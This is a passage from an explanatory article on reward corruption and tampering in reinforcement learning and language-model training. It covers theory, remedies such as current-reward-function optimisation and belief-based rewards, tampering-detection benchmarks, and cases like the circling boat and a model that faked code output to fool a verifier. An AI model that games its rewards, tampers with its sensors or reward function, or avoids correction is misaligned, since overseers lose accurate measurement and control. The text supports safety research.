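The same swap works with n rooms, where the lowest reward is 1/n. Adding rooms makes the result worse even though the proportion of faulty sensors falls. With 100 rooms, 2% of the sensors are faulty, yet the agent's worst-case regret is twice that of the robot that picks rooms at random.

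For the reward-maximising agent, this holds whatever it believes at the start, because the class contains only houses in which exactly one room reads 1. For the evidence-weighing agent, the theorem requires a belief b under which, in at least one house, the agent expects strictly more true reward from one room than from any other after seeing all the readings. This condition is needed because the construction works by spoiling the agent's preferred room.

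A belief drawn at random would satisfy this condition with probability 1. The exceptions are highly symmetric beliefs that produce ties. For example, suppose there is no limit on faults and an agent considers every combination of true rewards and corruption functions equally likely. It then expects 0.5 from every room whatever the readings are. The theorem does not apply to this agent, but the agent also learns nothing from its rewards.

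### Worst cases and prior beliefs

A designer may reasonably object that few robots live in the worst possible house. Everitt and colleagues defined the evidence-weighing agent as the best possible agent on average, with each house weighted by the probability that the agent gives it. Suppose the agent has seen the five readings, gives the house with rooms 1 and 5 swapped a probability of 1%, and settles in room 5. Its expected loss from the possible swap is then 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 a step. The designer has little to worry about if 1% is the right probability.

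The trouble is that the agent has no way to find out whether 1% is right. Under Bayes' rule, a history h changes the odds between two environments μ and μ′ like this:

b(μ | h) / b(μ′ | h) = [P(h | μ) / P(h | μ′)] × [b(μ) / b(μ′)]

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the first factor on the right usually moves away from 1 as data accumulate. Agents that start with different beliefs therefore come to agree, and a poor starting belief does only temporary harm. But if two houses have the same layout and the same readings, the first factor is exactly 1 for every history. An agent that starts out believing the honest house is 99 times as probable as the swapped one will still believe this after a million steps. The designer therefore has to get these odds right in advance and cannot use the rewards to check them.

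One common way to choose starting beliefs is Occam's razor, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this helps with a closely related problem, in which an agent watches a person and tries to infer what the person wants. The agent must infer both a reward function R and a *planner* p, the rule by which the person turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. They point out that the No Free Lunch theorem also applies here, with the person's imperfect behaviour taking the place of the false readings.

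Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting it, or may hate coffee and do the opposite of what would satisfy them. If a planner p and a reward function R together fit the behaviour, then so do −p and −R, where −p treats every reward function as p treats its negative. A program for the second pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity barely distinguishes between opposite accounts of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the simplest accounts include absurd ones, such as a person who wants nothing and happens to act this way. Their argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages make the sensible account the shortest.

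Mirror houses have a similar structure, with "1 −" in place of the minus sign, but the parallel is imperfect because a working sensor is simpler to describe than one that inverts its input. Occam's razor therefore favours an honest house over its mirror image. This gives the wrong answer for the robot in the shower, because "every sensor works" is a simpler hypothesis than "every sensor works except the one in the shower".

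So the objection succeeds if the designer has good independent grounds for the agent's starting beliefs, but not if the designer expects the agent to learn them from its rewards. The theorems also allow an agent to succeed in other ways. A robot that always stays in the kitchen does perfectly well in the original two-room house, although it would do badly in the mirror house. Theorem 16 does not cover policies that spread their time over many rooms, which is the idea behind quantilisation. The theorem's limit on faults also becomes much more useful when the robot can check a room's reward from other rooms. Designers who know more about how their sensors fail can make stronger assumptions, as Mancuso and colleagues did when they assumed that false rewards stand out sharply.

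### Why robust averaging works for random faults only

Several recent algorithms provably learn well from partly false rewards, which may seem to contradict the argument above. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) assume that each reward is corrupted independently with some probability ε below 1/2. An adversary can replace a corrupted reward with any number. Otherwise, the learner receives a genuine, possibly noisy reward.

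Like their 2024 algorithm, this one limits the influence of extreme rewards before averaging. After T steps, the error in the learned values is at most the sum of a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T and a term proportional to √ε, however large the false rewards are.

Maity and Mitra proved that no algorithm can avoid the √ε term when genuine rewards are noisy. As in the mirror argument, they construct two environments with different correct values and choose the false rewards so that a learner observes the same distribution in both. Because the adversary controls only a fraction ε of the rewards, it can disguise only a difference of order √ε. In the No Free Lunch theorem, the corruption function can hide any difference because it controls every reading from a state.

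When genuine rewards contain no noise, even the √ε term disappears. Maity and Mitra point out that the learner can then take the median of the rewards for each state and action. More than half of them are genuine, and the genuine ones are all equal, so the median equals the true reward.

Suppose the shower sensor fails at random on 40% of visits. Out of 1,000 readings, about 400 are 1 and 600 are 0. The mean is about 0.4, but the median is 0, the true reward. If the sensor fails on 60% of visits, the median is 1. If it fails on every visit, all 1,000 readings are 1, and so are their mean, their median and any trimmed average.

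In a house with 100 rooms that the robot visits equally often, one permanently broken sensor makes only 1% of the readings false. The algorithm would easily handle those errors if they were spread evenly over the rooms, as the coin toss ensures. But a broken sensor puts them all in one room, where every reading is false. Comparing readings between rooms would not solve the problem, because a rule that rejects rooms with unusually high readings would also reject a room that really was much better than the rest.

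*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* improves on Maity and Mitra's bound. That bound gets worse if the learner rarely tries some action, because a few false rewards then have a large effect. The newer algorithm collects rewards in batches and updates its table once per batch, which removes this dependence from the corruption term when only the rewards are false. It assumes no known limits on genuine rewards, so its corruption term is still of the order of √ε. An average is easier to protect when genuine values are known to lie in a fixed range, because the learner can clip every reading to that range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in a CRMDP, false readings on 5% of visits could shift the average by at most 0.05. A sensor that is always wrong could shift it by as much as 1, the full width of the range.

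Other researchers limit the total size of the false rewards instead of their frequency. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who changes rewards to steer a learner toward a particular policy. The attack counts as successful only if the sum of all the changes grows more slowly than the length of training. The attacker can keep this sum small by falsifying only the rewards for behaviour other than the desired one, because once the learner has adopted the desired behaviour, few rewards need to be changed.

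In some environments, no such attack works, even against a learner with no defences. But a short circuit isn't limited by an attacker's budget. The shower adds 1 to the true reward on every step the robot spends there, so the total corruption grows in proportion to that time. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) also measures corruption by its total size, and notes that without a limit on this total, the observed losses in its setting can be anything.

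Experiments with language models show a similar contrast between random and systematic errors. Developers often train these models on problems with checkable answers, using a program called a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. Suppose the verifier makes random errors, accepting a fraction ρ⁺ of incorrect answers and rejecting a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, and an incorrect one receives ρ⁺. The average reward is still higher for correct answers as long as ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ < 1.

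Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, a model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. But tolerance varies by model, and another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

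In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that accepted every answer containing a chosen word, an error that a model could learn to trigger. When the word was "python", one model learned to write imitation computer code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The verifier's low error rate at the start of training gave no protection, because the model's own behaviour drove the rate up.

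In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every answer, so the observed reward was near its maximum while true accuracy levelled off well below what correct rewards would have achieved. Egashira and colleagues then made the verifier stricter by accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial error rate but worsened final accuracy. They could measure the damage because they had chosen a task that also had a correct verifier.

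## How this differs from tampering with the reward function or the sensors

The robot in the shower walks into a room where the reward reading is already wrong and stays there, without tampering with its reward system. A more capable robot could get the same reading by rewriting the program that computes its reward so that the program returns 1 everywhere, or by taping a photograph of clean dishes over its camera. The robot gets a false reading of 1 in all three cases, but the causes differ, and so do the remedies that work.

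*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines both kinds of tampering in terms of what the designer assumed. Designers usually assume that the agent will not edit the reward program or the human feedback that trains it, and an agent that makes such an assumption fail commits *reward function tampering*. In *sensor tampering*, which the paper calls "RF-input tampering", the agent changes how the reward function's observations relate to the things that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. A robot that turns its head also changes its camera image, but within that range. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

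They treat it as a separate problem when the reward function already gives some states an unintended high reward. The agent can collect this reward by going to those states, without changing its reward function or its sensors. The boat-racing agent did this by hitting targets in the lagoon, for which the game already awarded points.

The shower is harder to classify. If the sensor fails only while the robot is under the water, the false reading depends only on where the robot is. If the short circuit is permanent, entering the shower has changed the sensor, which will still be faulty when the robot returns to the kitchen.

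### Tracing the path from action to reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows what an agent could gain by influencing each part of its situation. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can do so and the event would raise its observed reward. A variable can therefore be the target of such a goal only if it lies on a chain of arrows in the diagram from a decision to a reward. If no such chain passes through the reward function, the agent gains nothing by changing it. A chain that does pass through it doesn't prove that the agent has an instrumental goal to change it, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible.

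An agent can reach a falsely high reward along three chains:

- False report already present: action → state → reward
- Reward function tampering: action → reward function → reward
- Sensor tampering: action → sensor setting → observation → reward

Washing the dishes also follows the chain action → state → reward. The diagram therefore distinguishes tampering from doing the task, but it does not distinguish the shower from the kitchen. Those two differ only in whether the state's reported reward is correct, which the diagram does not show. To prevent tampering, a designer can try to cut the chains that pass through the reward function or the sensor setting and leave the task intact. The same remedy would not work for the shower, because cutting the chain from action to state to reward would leave the agent with no task.

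### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, not rocks, in a goal area, so the true reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks.

In the version with reward function tampering, the program computes the observed reward as

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

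The intended values are d = 1 and r = −1, but the program starts with the signs reversed. If the agent passes a tile where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. Two other tiles represent the numbers, and stepping on one flips the sign of that number.

Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, with room for all three in the goal area. The agent's options then lead to these rewards per step:

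| Behaviour | d | r | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the user, gather the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, gather the rocks | −1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Flip d, gather everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary reward-maximising agent flips d and gathers everything. Everitt and colleagues also count it as tampering when an agent avoids the user without editing anything, because the designer assumed the agent would pass the user and receive the correction.

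In the version with sensor tampering, the reward function is correct, but its only input is the agent's view, which covers four tiles next to the agent. It gives reward for each diamond in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area.

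When the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens also deprives the agent of information it may need for steering, which limits its motive to tamper. The motive is stronger when they have separate cameras, because the agent can cover the reward function's camera and still see where it is going.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box runs a program that converts each observation from the world into the one the agent receives. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can supply a new program with each action.

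Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. The reward-seeking agent would, and so would the goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, and the predicting agent, which tries to predict its observations correctly. The goal-seeking agent feeds itself the shortest series of observations that meets its goal, and the predicting agent feeds itself a series that is easy to predict. Both cut themselves off from the world. The reward-seeking agent only has to replace the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else.

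The fourth agent seeks knowledge, so it gains most from observations that rule out hypotheses about the world. The output of a program it wrote itself rules out very few, so Ring and Orseau argue that it would not use the box consistently.

They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets the box to output 0. The best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step and only the replacement of its code can lower that reward.

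### Judging the future by the present reward function

An ordinary agent plans to maximise the rewards it will receive, whatever function computes them at the time. Write F₁ for the reward function in force at step 1, F₂ for the one at step 2, and so on. At step k, the agent maximises

R(sₖ₊₁; Fₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; Fₖ₊₂) + …

where R(s; F) is the reward that function F gives to state s. If the agent can change F, it can raise this sum without doing anything useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber met the problem while designing Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to score all future states with the present function:

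R(sₖ₊₁; Fₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; Fₖ) + …

Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimisation*, where RF stands for reward function. In the gridworld, the starting reward function counts a diamond as −1. An agent that judges the future by this function has no reason to flip d, because flipping it would lead the agent to gather a diamond, which the function counts as a loss.

But the flip would still affect what the agent does later, and an agent can either take this into account or ignore it. An agent that takes it into account protects its present function by avoiding the user, and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores it plans as if its present function would guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers the diamond. Which agent is better depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidental changes to the reward function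 or about an agent that resists correction.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the version that ignores later changes has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, assuming that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that its reward depends only on the state. The first assumption would fail if, for example, other agents could inspect the function and cooperate only with agents whose function they liked. For the version that foresees changes, they prove that the only possible instrumental goal concerning the function is to preserve it. This proof also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world will develop.

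If the reward function never changes, Fₖ, Fₖ₊₁ and all later functions are the same, so the two sums above are equal and the robot still prefers the shower even with these methods. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward function.

They also discuss agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward. Such an agent has no reward function to tamper with, and would visit the user early to learn what they want. But it needs a rule for how likely each correction is under each possible intention. It cannot learn this rule from its data, because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to supply it, as with the starting beliefs of the evidence-weighing agent.

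*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a practical learner based on current-RF optimisation. When the learner receives an unexpected reward, it makes two copies of itself and trains one with the new experience and one without. It then scores the behaviour of both copies using its current estimates of reward, and keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. If the estimated return of any policy is within ε of the true return, accepting an experience can lower true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out.

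The rocks-and-diamonds world has a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the new learner did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The results were similar in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

One of these gridworlds contains a state that comes close to simply overstating its reward, a tile that gives a reward of 5 while the agent pushes a box the wrong way. The new learner resisted this too, although current-RF optimisation alone should not help. It did so because it had first trained in a version of the world without the false reward, so its estimates already favoured pushing the box the right way. As few as 300 training steps in that version were enough in every run. Without this earlier training, the new learner did no better than the ordinary one.

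A simpler learner supports this explanation. It froze its reward estimates after the clean training, without comparing copies, and matched the learner trained on true rewards in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, it began to exploit the false rewards and its true performance fell sharply. So the comparison adds some protection, but much of the protection comes from clean data, as it does from safe states in a CRMDP. If the false reward is present in the data from the start, the learner will learn to value it. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat race as an example where their check would allow circling.

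### Rewarding what the agent believes

Sensor tampering needs a different remedy because it changes the input to the reward function and leaves the function itself the same. Evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function does not help, since that function also rewards fake diamonds. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations.

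An agent that plans ahead needs a model that predicts its future observations from a summary of what it has learned so far. In the gridworld, the agent sees the real diamond before it covers its lens, and it can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake object. To predict what the agent will see after its view clears, the model has to track the real diamond's location. A reward function computed from this part of the model counts real diamonds, so covering the lens doesn't increase the reward.

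Everitt and colleagues show that this works only if observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has made progress on its task. If no future observation could reveal this progress, representing it would not help a model trained to predict observations.

The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Suppose one model stores 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that fits the first model would reward the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that foresees changes to its model may therefore try to prevent retraining. An agent has no motive to influence its model if it plans as though its current model will guide all its later actions, the reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

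The beliefs must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Wireheading is not the most urgent problem for an agent with a model that poor, but a model can also be wrong in a way that makes tampering seem to achieve the agent's goal. In one of Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, their method worked only with a model that tracked which tomatoes were actually watered.

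A reward function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations as input could also prevent sensor tampering in principle. In the gridworld, it could give reward only if the agent went up once, then right, then stopped. But a designer who could write such a function would already know the right policy and could program it directly.

If rewards are based on the robot's beliefs, the shower can short-circuit its reward sensor without doing harm, provided the designer can define good work in terms of things the robot has accurate beliefs about, such as clean dishes. Belief-based rewards do not help if the reward rule itself overvalues a state. The boat-racing agent could know exactly where it was and still receive points for circling. In a CRMDP, the agent's beliefs about what a state is worth come from the same false reward readings.

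### The vault and the camera

A designer who wants to reward a trained neural network's beliefs first has to find them in the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this problem well known with a thought experiment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a machine-learning model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. A planner could use the model to search for actions after which the diamond still appears on camera. Some of these actions protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and leave a false image in front of the camera.

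The predicted footage is the same in both cases, but to predict it correctly, the model may have had to work out that someone would tamper with the camera. ARC's 2021 report, quoted on GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, describes the problem of how to train a model to report such events when they are not visible on camera. This problem is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

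Training the model to answer questions as people do is not enough. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the problem by distinguishing two models that this training could produce. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence. Both give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, so those examples cannot show which one training produced. The mirror houses pose the same problem because the robot receives the same readings in both.

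*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed list of the contents includes the word "Diamond". When all three indicate a diamond, the case is a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a hard rock passes the hardness test, and the protector's code has replaced the functions behind the other two measurements.

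Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the code, then tried to tell real positives from fake ones using the model's internal activations. The training data included 5,000 trusted programs, made only from simple steps that never produce fakes. Another 20,000 were untrusted, and a tenth of those were fake positives, but the detection methods could not use labels showing which.

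One method uses examples of failed tampering. When the three measurements disagree, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations to distinguish programs whose measurements disagreed from trusted programs, then applied it to programs where all three measurements indicated a diamond.

This method and three others clearly beat simple baselines on the vault programs. It was the best method on a set of stories about an AI system with a profit target, in some of which the system tries to fool the auditors, but it was still far from perfect. Both tests used fixed sets of examples that the researchers had constructed, so they do not show how well the methods would work against a system that had learned to tamper through training.

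The methods did worst on a set of computer functions that pass all their tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first one, which passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Roger and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the difficulty of predicting the test outcomes. The example also differs from the vault because nobody has interfered with the tests. They were inadequate from the start, so the false report was already present and there are no failed attempts at tampering to learn from. The robot in the shower has the same problem, and it has only one reward sensor, so there is no second measurement to compare with the sensor's readings.

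Researchers are still working on how to read a model's knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a language model under several levels of oversight to try to make it behave in use as if an ideal evaluator were checking it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares how a model responds internally to each possible answer to a question, to find the one it recognises even if it gives a different answer. The paper also notes two weaknesses of earlier methods. A search for knowledge in the activations may instead find whichever feature is most prominent, and an adversary with access to the model's internals can evade a fixed detector.

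That second weakness matters especially if a detector supplies the reward, because learning then favors any internal state that the detector scores highly. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may be able to game a belief-based reward function by entering belief states that the function misreads. Such belief states are overstating states.

### Writing tampering as a corrupt reward MDP

A CRMDP has no separate symbols for the reward function and the sensors, but it can still represent tampering with either one if the designer includes its setting in the state.

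For example, a grid might have 25 tiles, all with correct readings and none worth more than 0.9. Adding a switch that sets every reading to 1 makes 50 states, because the state has to record both the agent's tile and the position of the switch. The readings are correct in the 25 states where the switch is off and false in the 25 where it is on.

Q-learning treats pressing the switch like any other move to a state with a higher reading, so the learner settles on the "on" side as it did in the shower. But the shower robot has to stay in one bad room to keep its high reading. With the switch on, every tile reads 1, so the learner has no reason to prefer any of them and its true reward depends on where it happens to go.

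The translation has a cost, because many guarantees for CRMDPs assume that only a few states misreport. One example concerns quantilisation, which means choosing at random among states with high readings. With n states, of which at most q misreport, Everitt and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper that in easy environments its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

A single false tile in a 25-tile grid gives a bound of 0.36. The switch raises this to 0.91. Adding a second switch that does the same thing raises it further:

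| Environment | States | Misreporting states | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false tile, no switch | 25 | 1 | 0.36 |
| One switch | 50 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Two switches | 100 | 75 | 0.98 |

Under the same assumptions, an agent that ignores its readings and picks states at random has a regret of at most about 0.5. So with even one switch, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than the one for random choice. In another of the paper's theorems, the agent can learn a state's reward by a majority vote among reports from other states, but this requires more than 2q voters. With q = 25, that is more than 50, and there are only 50 states.

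Counting misreporting states also leaves out how the errors arise. All 25 misreporting states have the switch on. If the designer can tell the agent that readings are correct when the switch is off, and that the switch doesn't affect a tile's true reward, the agent can learn all the true rewards with the switch off. The number of misreporting states then no longer matters.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) makes an assumption about the form of the errors instead of their number. In its model, an agent asks a user to rate possible actions. Each state may shift the ratings, as a button that adds points would, but the shift must be the same whichever action the agent asks about. Any number of states may misreport in this way. Decoupled approval, the paper's method for learning from ratings of actions other than the one just taken,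 relies on this assumption.

The translation also rules out current-RF optimisation, in which an agent scores future states with its present reward function. The agent must be able to apply that function to states it has not reached, but in a CRMDP it only receives a number from its current state. The model does not specify which part of the environment is the reward function, so two designers could describe the same switch as a change to the reward program or as an ordinary feature of the house. Because the agent in a CRMDP always knows its state, the model does not cover tampering that also hides the position of the switch.

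### The three cases compared

| | False report already present | Reward function tampering | Sensor tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Goes to the state | Changes the rule for computing reward, or its training | Changes the information the rule receives |
| Example | Circling for points in the boat race | Making rocks and diamonds both count as +1 | Covering the camera with fake diamonds |
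| Scoring the future by the present reward function | Does not help | Removes the motive to rewrite the function, under the stated assumptions | Does not help by itself |
| Rewards based on beliefs | Do not help if the rule overvalues the state | Do not help by themselves | Work if the beliefs are accurate and the reward function reads them correctly |
| As a CRMDP | Possibly only a few misreporting states | Half the states or more may misreport | Half the states or more may misreport |

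Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies, so that the agent uses its current reward function to score its predicted beliefs. This would address both kinds of tampering, but not states that already misreport their reward.

The names for these cases vary between papers. In the 2017 paper, "reward corruption" covers all three. In the 2021 paper, "reward tampering" covers only interference with the reward process. It excludes "gaming" a badly specified function, though the paper later describes sensor tampering as a kind of gaming. The 2021 paper also classes the delusion box as sensor tampering. That classification fits Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent well, but their reward-seeking agent overwrites the reward itself, which is closer to tampering with the reward function's output.

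Uesato and colleagues use "tampering" more broadly. Their examples include a personal assistant that gradually changes its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Roger and colleagues call measurement tampering a type of specification gaming, but in their blog post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, they call it a type of reward hacking and a specific case of eliciting latent knowledge. Opryshko and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any change in policy that raises the observed return and lowers the true return, whether or not the agent has interfered with anything.

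## Cases in games, simulations and language models

The robot in the shower is hypothetical, but researchers have trained real agents that settled on behaviour with a falsely high reward. Their observed reward is easy to establish, since they learned from it, but their true reward is harder to establish because someone has to decide what the designers wanted and measure it separately.

### A boat, a gripper and a rat

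In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the course, but they get no points for progress around it. OpenAI used the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how an agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing its movement so that they had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

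In Everitt and colleagues' model, the loop in the lagoon has a high observed reward but a true reward of 0, and the two rewards agree on most other routes. The game's scoring already contained the false report.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an endless run, the discounted sum adds and subtracts each potential after the first, leaving −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so circling gains nothing. The targets in the lagoon were not potential-based, because they gave points again on every lap.

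OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. But agents that learn from human feedback can also find false rewards. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents a method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The algorithm fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent learns from that function. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Another robot, meant to grasp objects, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. The hand held nothing, so the true reward was zero, but to the evaluators it looked like a successful grasp.

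This case is close to sensor tampering, because the evaluators judged the grasp from a camera image that the robot's position made misleading. But the robot did not alter the camera, and it had to move its hand near the object to do the task properly. One could therefore also call the position a state whose reward was overstated because the evaluators made a mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

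The word "wireheading" comes from a much older case. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds placed an electrode in or near a rat's hypothalamus and passed a half-second current through it whenever the rat entered one corner of an enclosure. Olds recalls in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* that the rat left the corner after the first stimulation but came back, and that it stayed after the third. Olds and a colleague, Peter Milner, then built a box where rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a pedal.

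Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that rats that received no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus commonly pressed it around 5,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. In another experiment, rats had 45 minutes a day to eat. When the same box also offered stimulation, they almost stopped eating, and they would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in.

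The corner resembles the shower because it gave the rat a strong reward signal but nothing it needed, and because the experimenter, not the rat, caused the false signal. The pedal is a less exact match, since the rat's own action delivered the current. "True reward" also has a looser meaning here because a rat has no designer whose goals could define it. The rat's health is the obvious substitute.

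The rats also differed from the Q-learning robot in two ways. First, some rats became satiated, and the robot has nothing like satiation. With the electrode in one part of the forebrain, a rat that pressed the pedal 1,000 times when it had one hour a day pressed it only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Second, stimulation could affect a rat's behavior after it ended. Two seconds of stimulation in the part of an enclosure that a rat liked least could change where it spent its time for up to seven days, whereas the robot left the shower one step after someone repaired the sensor.

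Of 76 electrodes that Olds placed around the midbrain and forebrain, 36 led rats to seek stimulation, 11 led them to avoid it, and the rest had no effect on motivation.

### Language models in gridworlds

The boat and the gripper became known because someone noticed odd behaviour. The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds published in 2017, make such failures measurable. Some of them have both an observed reward and a hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted and serves as the true reward.

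In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text so that language models could act in them. The model sees a grid of symbols and moves up, down, left or right for at most 50 steps. Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the worlds.

One world contains tomato plants that dry out and need watering. It also has a bucket that makes every plant look watered. At the bucket, the observed reward counts all the plants as watered, while the hidden reward counts only those that really are. This is sensor tampering. These are the averages over 100 episodes:

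| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

GPT-5-mini had the highest observed reward and the lowest hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct showed no gap between the two rewards and watered the most plants. None of the four models did well on either measure. An agent can reach a hidden reward of about 15 by watering, and an observed reward of about 55 by using the bucket. GPT-5-mini's observed reward of 13.26 therefore suggests that it used the bucket for only a small part of each episode.

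The prompts described the grid, the model's own symbol and the available moves, but neither the goal nor the rewards, so a model could have walked to the bucket without knowing the bucket's effect. The gap shows which behaviour a reward based on appearances would have encouraged, but not whether the models were trying to raise their score. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on the tomato world, so the experiment does not show whether training would have kept models at the bucket.

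They did train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four other worlds. In two of these, the observed and hidden rewards differ. One is a grid version of the boat race, where the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can do this by completing laps or by stepping on and off the same arrow tile. The other world has a short path through a tile that carries a penalty. The hidden reward always includes this penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, so the tile's observed reward is too high when the supervisor is absent.

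| World | Model size | Observed, before and after training | Hidden, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 7B | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat race | 14B | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |
| Absent supervisor | 7B | −50 → about 25 | −56 → about 10 |
| Absent supervisor | 14B | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |

Training raised the hidden reward as well as the observed one, because the untrained models did very badly by both. In the boat race, the trained models stopped improving at a hidden reward of about 0, while the observed reward suggested that they had learned the task. With the absent supervisor, they kept taking the short path. (The 7B figures for that world cover two of three runs; the third made little progress.)

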